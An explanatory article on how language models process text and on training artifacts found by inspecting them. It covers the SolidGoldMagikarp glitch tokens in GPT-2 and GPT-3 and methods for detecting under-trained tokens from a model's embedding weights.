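# Glitch Tokens, Massive Activations and Other Training Artifacts Found by Looking Inside Models

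## How text becomes numbers inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. It stores numbers called parameters, or weights, which stay fixed after training, and uses them to compute new numbers, called activations, for each input. Researchers in interpretability, a branch of AI research, study these numbers directly rather than judging a model only by what it writes. They sometimes find values that look wrong, such as a word vector that training hardly changed or a single activation thousands of times larger than its neighbours. Many of these are training artifacts, which are unintended properties that come from how developers built or trained the model.

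Knowing what the normal numbers inside a language model do makes it easier to see why others are abnormal. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives an example in which a model predicts the word after "So long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 44% to "all" and 33% to "the". Nearly all current language models use the same handful of operations to turn text into such probabilities.

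### Cutting text into tokens

Before text reaches the network, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The network receives these numbers, not letters. Most common English words are one token each, usually with the preceding space attached, so the example comes to five tokens. Other languages need more tokens per word. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words.

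Most tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted it for translation systems in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, because a list of whole words always leaves some words out. BPE starts from single characters, finds the pair of symbols that appears side by side most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) run it on the toy text "set new new renew reset renew". Merges stay inside words, and a space (written ␣ here) belongs to the word after it.

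| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New vocabulary entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + e | 4 | ne |
| 2 | ne + w | 4 | new |
| 3 | ␣ + r | 3 | ␣r |

(At the first merge, "e" followed by "w" is just as frequent, so the program picks one of the two.) A fourth merge produces "␣re", an English prefix found only by counting. To tokenize new text, the program replays the merges in the order it learned them. It splits a word that was not in its training text into known pieces, so "lower" might become "low" and "er".

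After the second merge, every "ne" in the toy text is part of a "new", but "ne" stays in the vocabulary. Sennrich and colleagues noticed this effect in 2015. In their data, "safeguar" became a symbol on the way to "safeguard" and never occurred on its own again. They found no such leftovers when they tested their system, but proposed an easy fix in case anyone did.

Real tokenizers usually start from the 256 possible bytes rather than letters and perform tens of thousands of merges. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has 50,257 vocabulary entries, Meta's Llama 3 has 128,256, and Google's Gemma has 256,000.

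Developers train the tokenizer separately, before the model, and often on different text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes the usual practice as running a custom algorithm on a smaller dataset, which ideally resembles the model's training data. The developers of GPT-NeoX, an open model, trained the tokenizer and the model on the same collection. But GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 use the tokenizer that OpenAI built for GPT-2, although their developers trained them on other data. A string that was common in the tokenizer's training text can then be rare or absent in the model's, which produces an under-trained token, a vocabulary entry that the model has hardly ever processed in training. Some under-trained tokens, including the well-known " SolidGoldMagikarp", are glitch tokens, which make a model behave bizarrely.

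### Embeddings and the residual stream

The network first looks up each token in a large table that has one row for every vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers, called the token's input embedding. Training places tokens with similar uses close together, so "sweet" ends up closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "soup". The vectors had 512 numbers in the original transformer, the 2017 design that all these models follow, and can have more than ten thousand in large models.

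A second table does the reverse job at the end of the network. It holds an output embedding for each token, which the model uses to score that token as a candidate for the next position. Some developers save memory by using one table for both jobs, in which case the embeddings are called "tied". Land and Bartolo report that GPT-2 and Gemma have tied embeddings, while the Llama and Mistral models they examined have two tables.

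Between the two tables, each token position carries a running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named it the residual stream and defined it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The layers have no other channel between them. Each one reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. A layer consists of two blocks, an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and a model stacks anywhere from a dozen layers to a hundred or so. If h is the vector at one position and F is whatever the block computes, every block performs the same update:

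h → h + F(RMSNorm(h))

The plus sign means that each block adds to the stream without overwriting it, so a very large number that an early block adds to one coordinate, or dimension, will still be there many layers later unless another block adds its negative.

### Attention

Attention is the only step that moves information from one token to another. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" needs information from "chicken" and "road", which an attention block can supply. The block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights.

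A head turns every token's vector into three shorter ones, as Jurafsky and Martin set out step by step. The query represents the token as the one now looking for information, the key represents it as a possible match, and the value is the content it passes on if it matches. The head compares the current token's query with the key of every token up to and including itself by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and summing. That gives one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values. In the notation of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer:

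Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and dₖ is the number of dimensions in each key. Dividing the scores by √dₖ keeps them from growing too large. Language models also mask later tokens, because otherwise the model could copy the next token instead of learning to predict it.

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the weights are always positive and always sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Three scores of −5 might suggest that no token is relevant, but they give each token a weight of one third, exactly as three scores of +5 would. A head therefore has no direct way to attend to nothing. For the weighted average to contribute little, the head has to attend to tokens whose values are small.

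Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself, with weight 1, and it is the only token that every other position can attend to.

### Feed-forward blocks, RMSNorm and the output

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it, typically to three or four times its length, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to its original length. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one common reading of this block as a memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the input and the second holds what to add to the stream when a pattern is present.

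Both kinds of block receive a rescaled copy of the stream. RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization, divides a vector by the typical size of its entries:

RMSNorm(x) = x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

In practice, the model then multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed this method in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* as a version of layer normalization that needs less computation. Layer normalization, the earlier standard, also subtracts the mean. They found comparable accuracy, with running times 7% to 64% shorter depending on the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral and Qwen, three of the best-known families of open models, among those that use this method.

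Dividing by RMS(x) gives every vector the same length, √n, but keeps the proportions between its entries, so doubling every entry doesn't change the result. For example, RMSNorm leaves a vector of four 1s unchanged. If the last entry is 1,000 instead, the root mean square rises to about 500, and the block receives 0.002, 0.002, 0.002 and 2. The extreme value shrinks the other three almost to zero, and making it ten times larger would hardly change what the block receives from that dimension.

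Early transformers normalized each block's output, but current ones normalize its input, which is why RMSNorm appears inside the brackets of the update rule. This arrangement, called pre-norm, does not rescale the stream itself, so huge values can build up there while every block still receives an input of ordinary length.

After the last layer, the model normalizes once more and compares the vector at the final token, "for", with the output embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are called logits. A second softmax converts them into probabilities, including the 44% for "all". To write text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

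### How training sets the numbers

All the weights start as small, mostly random numbers. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, from the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "all", a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives a loss of 2.53. Gradient descent then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Training repeats this on as many as tens of trillions of tokens.

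Hardly anyone uses gradient descent in that plain form. The usual optimizer, the procedure that sets how far each weight moves, is Adam or a close variant. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses the second to scale the first. A weight whose gradients are consistently tiny can therefore move about as far per step as one whose gradients are large. Researchers have connected this weight-by-weight scaling with outlier dimensions, which are coordinates of the residual stream whose values are unusually large across many tokens.

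Most developers add weight decay, which shrinks each weight by a small fraction at every step to keep weights from growing needlessly large. For most weights, gradients counteract this shrinkage. But if the embeddings are untied, the input embedding of a token that never appears gets no gradient, so, as Land and Bartolo point out, only weight decay changes it. If it shrank by 0.01% per step, it would be about 37% of its original length after 10,000 steps. If the developers exempt embeddings from decay, it stays near its random starting value. The token's output embedding does get gradients, because the final softmax covers the whole vocabulary. Each training step lowers the scores of all the wrong tokens, including those that are never right.

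Perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Perplexity depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, so comparing it between models with different vocabularies can be misleading.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of material, turns that model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide fine-tuning into three stages: training on instructions with good responses, training on pairs of responses in which people or another model preferred one, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

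### From an odd number to its cause

The tokenizer, the data, the architecture, the optimizer and fine-tuning together make up the training pipeline, and an artifact can enter at any point in it. An artifact need not be harmful, and a model may even come to depend on one. Explaining it means answering four questions:

- What anomaly did researchers see?
- Where inside the model did it sit?
- What caused it?
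- What did developers change?

The first two mainly require measurement. Anyone with a model's weights can list the shortest embeddings or record which layer first adds an extreme value to the stream. The cause is harder to establish because several anomalies often appear in the same place, and any of them might be producing the others. The best evidence comes from retraining the model without the suspected cause and checking whether the anomaly disappears. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) did this for two anomalies that tend to affect the same tokens. A massive activation is a single enormous value in the stream, and an attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention whatever it means. By changing the normalization, they could suppress the massive activations and keep the sinks, so the sinks do not depend on massive activations.

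## SolidGoldMagikarp and the tokens GPT-3 could not repeat

In early 2023, users who asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" got the answer "distribute". The string became the best-known glitch token, one of about 140 vocabulary entries that caused strange behaviour in OpenAI's models of the time. Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found these tokens that January while working on something else at SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They described the search in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), published on February 5.

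### Strange strings near the centre of the embeddings

Rumbelow and Watkins wanted a method for finding the prompt that makes a model most likely to produce a chosen word. With image classifiers, researchers can start from a random picture and use gradient descent to adjust the pixels. Text is harder because prompts are made of discrete tokens. The search can adjust embeddings gradually instead, but it has to end close to a real token's embedding, and it only works if tokens with related meanings have similar embeddings.

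Rumbelow and Watkins ran k-means clustering on the embeddings to study how the tokens were arranged. This algorithm starts with arbitrary centres, assigns every token to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its tokens, and repeats. Many of the clusters made sense and reappeared when the algorithm started from different centres. They then looked up the token closest to each cluster's centre and got strings such as " TheNitromeFan", " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "cloneembedreportprint", where one might expect typical members. The same few tokens appeared run after run, usually next to the centres of clusters they did not belong to.

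Many of these tokens lay close to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 embeddings, which is not at zero. The researchers had first guessed, wrongly, that the tokens had the smallest norms, meaning that their vectors were closest to zero. The tokens' position near the centroid explains the odd clustering result. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, even the members of a coherent cluster lie some way from its centre, so a token near the centroid can be closer to that centre than any of them. The same token can be closest to the centres of many clusters, although it belongs to only one.

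OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, so all these measurements come from GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary. In GPT-J, a typical token is 1.00 from the centroid. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from it, and only four tokens are closer.

In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), however, Rumbelow and Watkins reported that the same tokens tend to lie as far as possible from the centroid in GPT2-xl, the largest version of GPT-2. The tokens closest to the centroid in that model are ordinary ones like " It" and " That". They also tested how well each model could copy 85 of the strange tokens. Each prompt gave three examples of a string followed by the same string, then a new string for the model to repeat.

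| Model | Embeddings | Usual position of the strange tokens | Strange tokens copied | English words copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | Tied | Near the centroid | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 |
| GPT2-xl | Tied | Far from the centroid | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 |
| GPT-J | Untied | Near the centroid | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 |

The models did about as well on nonsense strings as on English words (89, 94 and 100 out of 100), so unfamiliar text is not a problem in itself. The tokenizer splits a nonsense string into several well-trained tokens, but it turns " SolidGoldMagikarp" into a single token that the model may never have processed before.

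### Asking GPT-3 to repeat every token

Rumbelow and Watkins discovered the odd behaviour when they asked ChatGPT about the strings, after a web search turned up little. They then tested the strings systematically on davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Unlike with ChatGPT, they could set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer.

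They put each of the 50,257 tokens into a prompt that asked the model to repeat it. A program compared the answers with the tokens, ignoring quotation marks and capitalization, and cleared all but a few thousand. They then gave the remaining tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50 and asked it to repeat each list. That left 374 tokens that both models had trouble with. The procedure would have missed any token that only ChatGPT failed to repeat.

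Rumbelow and Watkins classed 241 of the 374 tokens as "merely confused". These are mostly pieces of words that rarely stand alone, and ChatGPT tended to complete them, for example turning "bsite" into "website" and "ignty" into "sovereignty". The other 133 were "truly weird", meaning that they made ChatGPT stall or substitute something unrelated, or made davinci-instruct-beta produce something insulting, sinister or bizarre. They call this definition "somewhat fuzzy", and they later added a few more tokens to the list.

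ChatGPT most often stopped after the opening quotation mark. In some cases it consistently gave a different word or number, such as "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "182" for " TheNitromeFan". The answers from davinci-instruct-beta were more varied. Many were evasions like "I can't hear you," and others spelled out an unrelated word letter by letter. The prompt with "StreamerBot" produced "You're a jerk." About 15% of the thousands of answers contained the fragment " newcom", a normal token that the models can repeat without difficulty.

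Some substitutions seem to come from a model's original training rather than from the fine-tuning that made it an assistant. In a Twitter thread from February 2, 2023, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, one user reported that ChatGPT and the related model text-davinci-003 reliably substituted "distribute", while text-davinci-002 substituted "disperse" and code-davinci-002 frequently produced both. The user had been using such answers to work out which base model OpenAI had built each assistant from.

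The answers also varied at temperature 0, where the model should give the same answer every time. With the token " guiActiveUn", davinci-instruct-beta produced "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that tiny rounding errors caused this. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 30.1% and 30.0%, a small error can reverse their order and change the rest of the output. Other users saw probabilities shift by about 1% between identical calls on ordinary prompts too. That supports the guess and suggests that the glitch tokens only made an existing imprecision visible by producing more near-ties, though nobody outside OpenAI could check this directly.

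### Where the strings came from

Rumbelow and Watkins proposed a partial explanation. OpenAI had built the vocabulary from scraped web text but chosen the models' training text more carefully, which would have left some tokens under-trained.

Much of the evidence for this explanation came from tracing where the strings originated. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is the name of a Reddit user who took part in r/counting, a forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. " TheNitromeFan", " RandomRedditorWithNo", " Smartstocks" and " Adinida" are other names from the forum's leaderboard, whose most active members had posted tens or hundreds of thousands of times. Comments that contain only a number are likely to be filtered out of training data. The models may still have seen a few examples, since ChatGPT sometimes treated these names as numbers.

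Most of the other strings come from text that people rarely read:

- **Computer games:** " attRot" is one of ten tokens from the files of Kerbal Space Program, a space-flight game. "ForgeModLoader" comes from Minecraft logs and "PsyNetMessage" from Rocket League logs. Another group, including " Leilan" and " Mechdragon", comes from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.
- **Online shops:** "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" and "isSpecialOrderable" are fields in the code behind a shop's product pages.
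- **Website menus:** "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" is the row of buttons on Pastebin, a site for sharing text, with the spaces missing.

GPT-2's tokenizer numbers its entries in the order it created them, so the numbering shows how byte-pair encoding built these strings. "reportprint" is number 30,897, "embedreportprint" is 30,898 and "cloneembedreportprint" is 30,899. "rawdownload" follows at 30,905, and the complete string at 30,906. The algorithm always merges the most frequent pair, so these pieces must have been almost equally frequent, as they would be if they nearly always appeared together. Once the complete string existed, the tokenizer hardly ever used the shorter ones. They are leftovers, like the "safeguar" that Sennrich and colleagues had noticed. Another is " practition", left over from " practitioner", and explaining it doesn't require any difference between the two bodies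 of text.

Another forum member later counted how many of the 20,610 files in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, contained each token. "EStreamFrame" and "assetsadobe" appeared in no files, and "EngineDebug" appeared in three. Many of the rarest tokens were on Rumbelow and Watkins's list, and most of those the member tried in GPT-2 behaved as glitch tokens.

But rarity does not explain every token on the list. The token ".[", which often comes before a footnote number on Wikipedia, was in 20,604 of the files. Each file contains many web pages, so the count exaggerates how common the token is, but it is clearly not rare. The same researcher suggested that the problem tokens are those that do not help to predict the text after them. GPT-2 might learn to ignore such tokens, and then have no information to use when asked about them. Nobody has tested this idea thoroughly.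 The origins of some tokens also remain unclear, including "?????-?????-", which is absent from OpenWebText and led davinci-instruct-beta to produce one of its cruder insults.

The evidence for the mismatch is strong but indirect. OpenAI has not released the text it used for the tokenizer, OpenWebText only approximates GPT-2's training data, and GPT-3 had a larger training set. No one retrained GPT-3 with a different tokenizer to see whether the behaviour went away. The closest test is a comparison with models that use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, whose developers built it from the same collection they used for training. Those models seem to have far fewer glitch tokens of this sort, if any.

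### How training treats a token that never appears

The mismatch explains why the models had no training on these tokens, but not why the embeddings ended up near the centroid in one model and far from it in another. Rumbelow and Watkins said in their first post that they had no good explanation for the clustering. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replied with one based on whether a model has one embedding table or two.

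If a model has separate tables for input and output embeddings, gradients never reach an unused token's input embedding, so when a user types the token, the later layers receive a vector they have never learned to process. Gradients do reach the token's output embedding, and the model learns never to produce it. Nanda understood from someone who had worked on GPT-3 that it had two separate tables.

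GPT-2 uses a single table for both input and output. An unused token gets no gradient from the input side, so the output side alone determines how training moves its vector. Training pushes the vector to a position that gives the token a very low score, and the model uses that same vector when the token appears as input. Nanda concluded that Rumbelow and Watkins's clustering results were an artefact of how OpenAI had trained GPT-2 and would not carry over to GPT-3.

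McCormick (2025) independently supports the part about scores. Drawing on a notebook by Nanda, McCormick describes a built-in bias in GPT-2 for or against each token. The bias is most positive for frequent words such as "the" and "and", and most negative for rare tokens such as "RandomRedditor" and "SolidGoldMagikarp".

The argument also helps explain how far glitch tokens lie from the centroid. Training can keep a token's score low by making its vector point away from a direction that is always present in the final residual stream, or by making the vector small so that the built-in bias keeps the score down. Nanda found both patterns among GPT-2's rarest tokens. This matches Rumbelow and Watkins's measurements in GPT2-small, where many glitch tokens lie near the centroid but four of the 20 most distant tokens, including "soDeliveryDate" and "natureconservancy", are also glitch tokens. The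 argument does not explain why most glitch tokens lie far from the centroid in GPT2-xl. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the models might have started from different random values.

GPT-J provides a partial check because it has GPT-2's vocabulary but separate input and output embedding tables. The 28 tokens closest to its centroid are all glitch tokens or unusual single bytes, at distances of 0.061 to 0.065. One would expect such similar distances if training had left these vectors unchanged. Glitch tokens can therefore lie near the centroid in a model with two tables too, although for a different reason than in GPT-2. It is unknown whether they did in GPT-3, because its embeddings are not public.

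### Why a model may be unable to output a token

Low scores make a token unlikely, but the position of its output embedding can make it impossible to output at temperature 0, where the model always picks the highest-scoring token. A token's score is the dot product of the model's final vector h and the token's output embedding u. If u is exactly at the centroid of all the output embeddings, the token's score is the average of all the tokens' scores, whatever h is. An average can't be higher than every number that went into it, so some other token always scores at least as high.

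The same is true of any interior point, meaning a point that is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings. If the weights λ are not negative and sum to 1, then:

u = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

h·u = λ₁(h·u₁) + λ₂(h·u₂) + … + λₙ(h·uₙ) ≤ the largest of the scores h·uᵢ

In a two-dimensional example, three tokens lie at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and a fourth lies inside their triangle at (0.1, 0.1). If h is (1, 1), which points straight at the fourth token, the scores are 1, 1, −2 and 0.2. The fourth token does not get the highest score when h points in this direction or any other.

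*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* (2023) tested whether the glitch tokens are in this position by replacing h with random vectors and recording which token scored highest. The 510 tokens that never scored highest included 85 of the 133 "truly weird" ones, among them " SolidGoldMagikarp". In a control run with 50,257 random embeddings, every embedding scored highest at least 16 times, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the 510.

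Many glitch tokens are therefore probably interior points, though some could still win in a narrow range of directions that the random vectors missed. The explanation also doesn't cover the other 48 tokens, each of which won at least once. Most of the 510 were not on the weird list, so being hard to output does not by itself cause bizarre answers.

The geometry would fit the copying results for GPT-2. A token far from the centroid is more likely to have the highest score in some direction, and GPT2-xl, where the glitch tokens are far from it, copied about half of them, compared with about a fifth for GPT2-small. But the two models also differ in size, and nobody moved the embeddings to see whether copying improved.

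It is less clear why one particular word comes out instead. For some tokens in GPT2-small, a vector pointing along the token's own output embedding gives a higher score to a different token, and one forum member predicted that the model would output that other token instead. GPT2-small could not output the glitch tokens, but it did not produce the predicted substitutes, so this does not explain why GPT-3 produced "distribute".

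### The patch and the new vocabularies

On February 14, 2023, nine days after publishing their post, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note saying that ChatGPT appeared to have been patched. They could still get strange answers from OpenAI's older models, particularly davinci-instruct-beta.

OpenAI has not documented what it changed in ChatGPT. It might have filtered the strings, trained the model further, or replaced the model with one that used a different tokenizer. A different tokenizer would remove the cause of the problem, because it would split " SolidGoldMagikarp" into several ordinary tokens.

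Rumbelow and Watkins had expected GPT-4 to keep the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but OpenAI released it in March 2023 with a new vocabulary about twice as large. OpenAI has not said whether glitch tokens influenced the change. It had other reasons to make it, since a larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens for the same text, which makes a model cheaper to run. The timing also makes it doubtful that the posts prompted the change, because a developer has to choose a tokenizer before pretraining.

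The new vocabulary removed these tokens but did not fix the cause. By April 2023, users had found other glitch tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4o's vocabulary later introduced a different set. Developers outside OpenAI also kept using GPT-2's tokenizer, so a faster way to find such tokens was useful.

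## Detecting under-trained tokens from a model's weights

In 2023, researchers listed GPT-3's glitch tokens by asking the model to repeat all 50,257 entries in its vocabulary. Land and Bartolo, at the AI company Cohere, published a method in 2024 that needs far fewer prompts. They check the tokenizer for errors, rank the remaining tokens by their embeddings, and prompt the model with only the most suspicious 2%. They tried this on 24 open models and found under-trained tokens in every one, usually between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary.

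### Checking the tokenizer

Some faults can be found without looking at the neural network. Land and Bartolo turn each token into text and run the tokenizer on that text. If this doesn't return the original token, the token is unreachable, meaning no ordinary input produces it. Unreachable tokens usually come from configuration errors or conflicts between the learned vocabulary and tokens added by hand. In Cohere's Command R models, for example, more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens were unreachable, and their embeddings showed no sign of training.

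This test works only for tokens that are valid text. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters. Byte-pair encoding can therefore produce a token that holds only part of a character, which Land and Bartolo call a partial UTF-8 sequence. Thirteen of the 256 possible bytes never occur in valid UTF-8, but many vocabularies include a token for each of them.

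Land and Bartolo list partial sequences and unreachable tokens separately and leave them out of the later steps, because a program can't easily write a test prompt for a token that ordinary text doesn't produce.

### Two signs in the embeddings

The next step depends on whether the model has separate tables for input and output embeddings. If it does, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the norm, or length, of the input embedding e:

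‖e‖ = √(e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²)

For a token that never appears, only weight decay changes this vector. In its usual form, weight decay multiplies the vector at each step by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.0003, a coefficient of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the fraction left at the end is:

(1 − 0.0003 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

The vector shrinks to about 5% of its original length. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so the vector shrinks less. If the rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero, about 22% of the length remains. Gradients keep the embeddings of common tokens from shrinking like this. For most models, a plot of the embedding norms therefore has a second, smaller peak near zero, which contains the under-trained tokens.

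A model with tied embeddings needs a different measure, because the output layer's gradient changes every token's embedding at every training step. If the final vector at some position is h and the model gives probability p to an incorrect next token, plain gradient descent moves that token's embedding by a small multiple of −p × h, away from h. A token that is never correct gets only updates like this, which together move its embedding away from the model's average final vector. All unused tokens get nearly the same updates, so their embeddings end up pointing in similar directions.

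To find that direction, Land and Bartolo start with k tokens that are almost certainly unused, such as placeholders that developers reserved for later or bytes that don't occur in UTF-8. They average the output embeddings of these tokens:

u_ref = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ) / k

They then rank every token by the cosine distance between its output embedding u and this reference:

C(u, u_ref) = 1 − (u · u_ref) / (‖u‖ ‖u_ref‖)

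The distance is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones, so the tokens with the smallest distances are the most suspicious.

Detection may be less reliable when all the embeddings in a model share a large common component, because even unrelated tokens then look similar. This is noticeable in Google's Gemma models. Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average embedding first and, in a separate test, removing the main direction in which the embeddings vary, but neither correction helped consistently. On Gemma 2B, one raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310 and the other lowered it to 2,889.

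### Confirming the candidates

Land and Bartolo use three prompts to test the 2% of tokens with the oddest embeddings, because an odd embedding does not prove that a token causes trouble. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly and shows about 20 identical trials. The second asks what the token means, after an example in which an assistant quotes an unfamiliar phrase and then says it has no meaning. The third repeats the token over and over.

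If the tested token is normal, each prompt makes it very likely to come next. The model generates three tokens per prompt, and Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives the tested token at any of those positions. They confirm the token as under-trained if this probability is below 1%. This threshold is strict, because a token with a probability of 5% would not be confirmed even though the model would almost never repeat it correctly.

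Land and Bartolo could check the whole procedure on OLMo v1.7, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, because its training data is public. The embedding measures tracked how often each token occurred in that data, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. They then ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. When they tested only the 993 tokens with the smallest input norms, 2% of the total, they found 175 of the 191, or 92%. Four alternative measures gave between 177 and 179, so the result hardly depends on the exact measure.

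### One tokenizer, different training data

Land and Bartolo found that the number of under-trained tokens varied widely between models. In this selection of their results, the last column is the number of confirmed tokens divided by the vocabulary size.

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed / tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Own | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| Pythia 6.7B | GPT-NeoX | 14 / 993 | 0.03% |
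| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 / 993 | 0.35% |
| GPT-2 XL | Own | 67 / 999 | 0.13% |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2 | 103 / 999 | 0.20% |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Llama 2 7B | Own | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4, extended | 556 / 2,540 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | Own | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | Own | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | GPT-4, extended | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.62% |

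The comparison between GPT-NeoX and OLMo is the clearest evidence that a mismatch between the tokenizer's training text and the model's causes under-trained tokens. GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were both trained on a text collection called the Pile, and only 10 candidates failed the test. OLMo uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different data, and 178 failed. Pythia, which also uses the tokenizer and was trained on the Pile, had 14. Similarly, GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer and have more under-trained tokens than GPT-2 does. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed under-trained token in both, but not in GPT-2.

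However, these comparisons use existing models, which also differ in other ways. GPT-NeoX and Pythia apply weight decay only to the embeddings of tokens in the current batch, so unused embeddings keep their small starting values. OLMo v1.7 also shrinks the unused ones. Land and Bartolo think this choice may affect how badly a model handles rare tokens, but they knew of no systematic test in recent models. The difference in weight decay could explain part of the gap between 10 and 178. A cleaner experiment would train the same model twice, with the same tokenizer but different training text.

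Matching data doesn't explain everything either. The two Gemma models share a tokenizer, but the smaller one has four times as many confirmed tokens. Vocabulary size also matters. The Qwen developers added about 50,000 entries to GPT-4's large vocabulary, and 83% of the candidates in Qwen1.5 32B failed, so there are almost certainly more under-trained tokens below the 2% cut-off.

Land and Bartolo could trace a few tokens to the document they came from, because the developers of StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, published the text they used for the tokenizer. Several long tokens made of run-together "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text came from a single file that demonstrates how long a variable name can be in Java. "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for the Swiss German of eastern Switzerland, came from a list of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect. Byte-pair encoding counts how often a pair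 of symbols occurs, not how many documents contain it, so one repetitive file can add a token to the vocabulary.

### Bugs found along the way

Several odd tokens turned out to be symptoms of software errors, some of which developers then fixed. Land and Bartolo describe four in particular:

- Gemma had special tokens for HTML tags, but its tokenizer split the tags into pieces before it could match them. The Gemma team released a fix after receiving the report.
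- Stability AI's StableLM2 splits numbers into single digits, so the longer numbers in the vocabulary it took from OpenAI should have been unreachable. They showed up only as untrained, which exposed a configuration error in one of the two versions of the tokenizer. Disabling that version solved the problem.
- Command R's vocabulary contained fragments of the English flag emoji followed by invisible characters. They came from an open-source program for extracting text from Wikipedia, in a step that converts pictures of flags into emojis. Land and Bartolo submitted a correction, which is now part of the program, though other models may have used the faulty version.
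- OLMo had more than 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, because tokens for several spaces in a row took precedence over them. An OLMo researcher traced this partly to an incompatible change in version 0.14 of a widely used tokenizer library. Many of these tokens had been common enough in training to have normal embeddings, which suggests that the software changed after the developers prepared the training text. Land and Bartolo report no fix in this case.

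Other tokens suggest mistakes that nobody has fully explained. The vocabulary of Yi, a Chinese-English model, includes "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as "\n", so these may have been "\nConsequently" and "\nInterestingly" before the backslash was lost. In GPT-2, the tokens for the tab and the carriage return (an invisible character used to end lines in Windows files) appear untrained. Users' text often contains both characters, so OpenAI may have cleaned the training text differently from users' input.

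Based on these errors, Land and Bartolo recommend that developers process text identically for the tokenizer, the training run and the finished model, and choose tokenizer data that resembles the model's training data. They also recommend converting every token to text and back before training starts, and looking for under-trained tokens after a small test run, when the vocabulary is still easy to change.

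### What the embeddings miss

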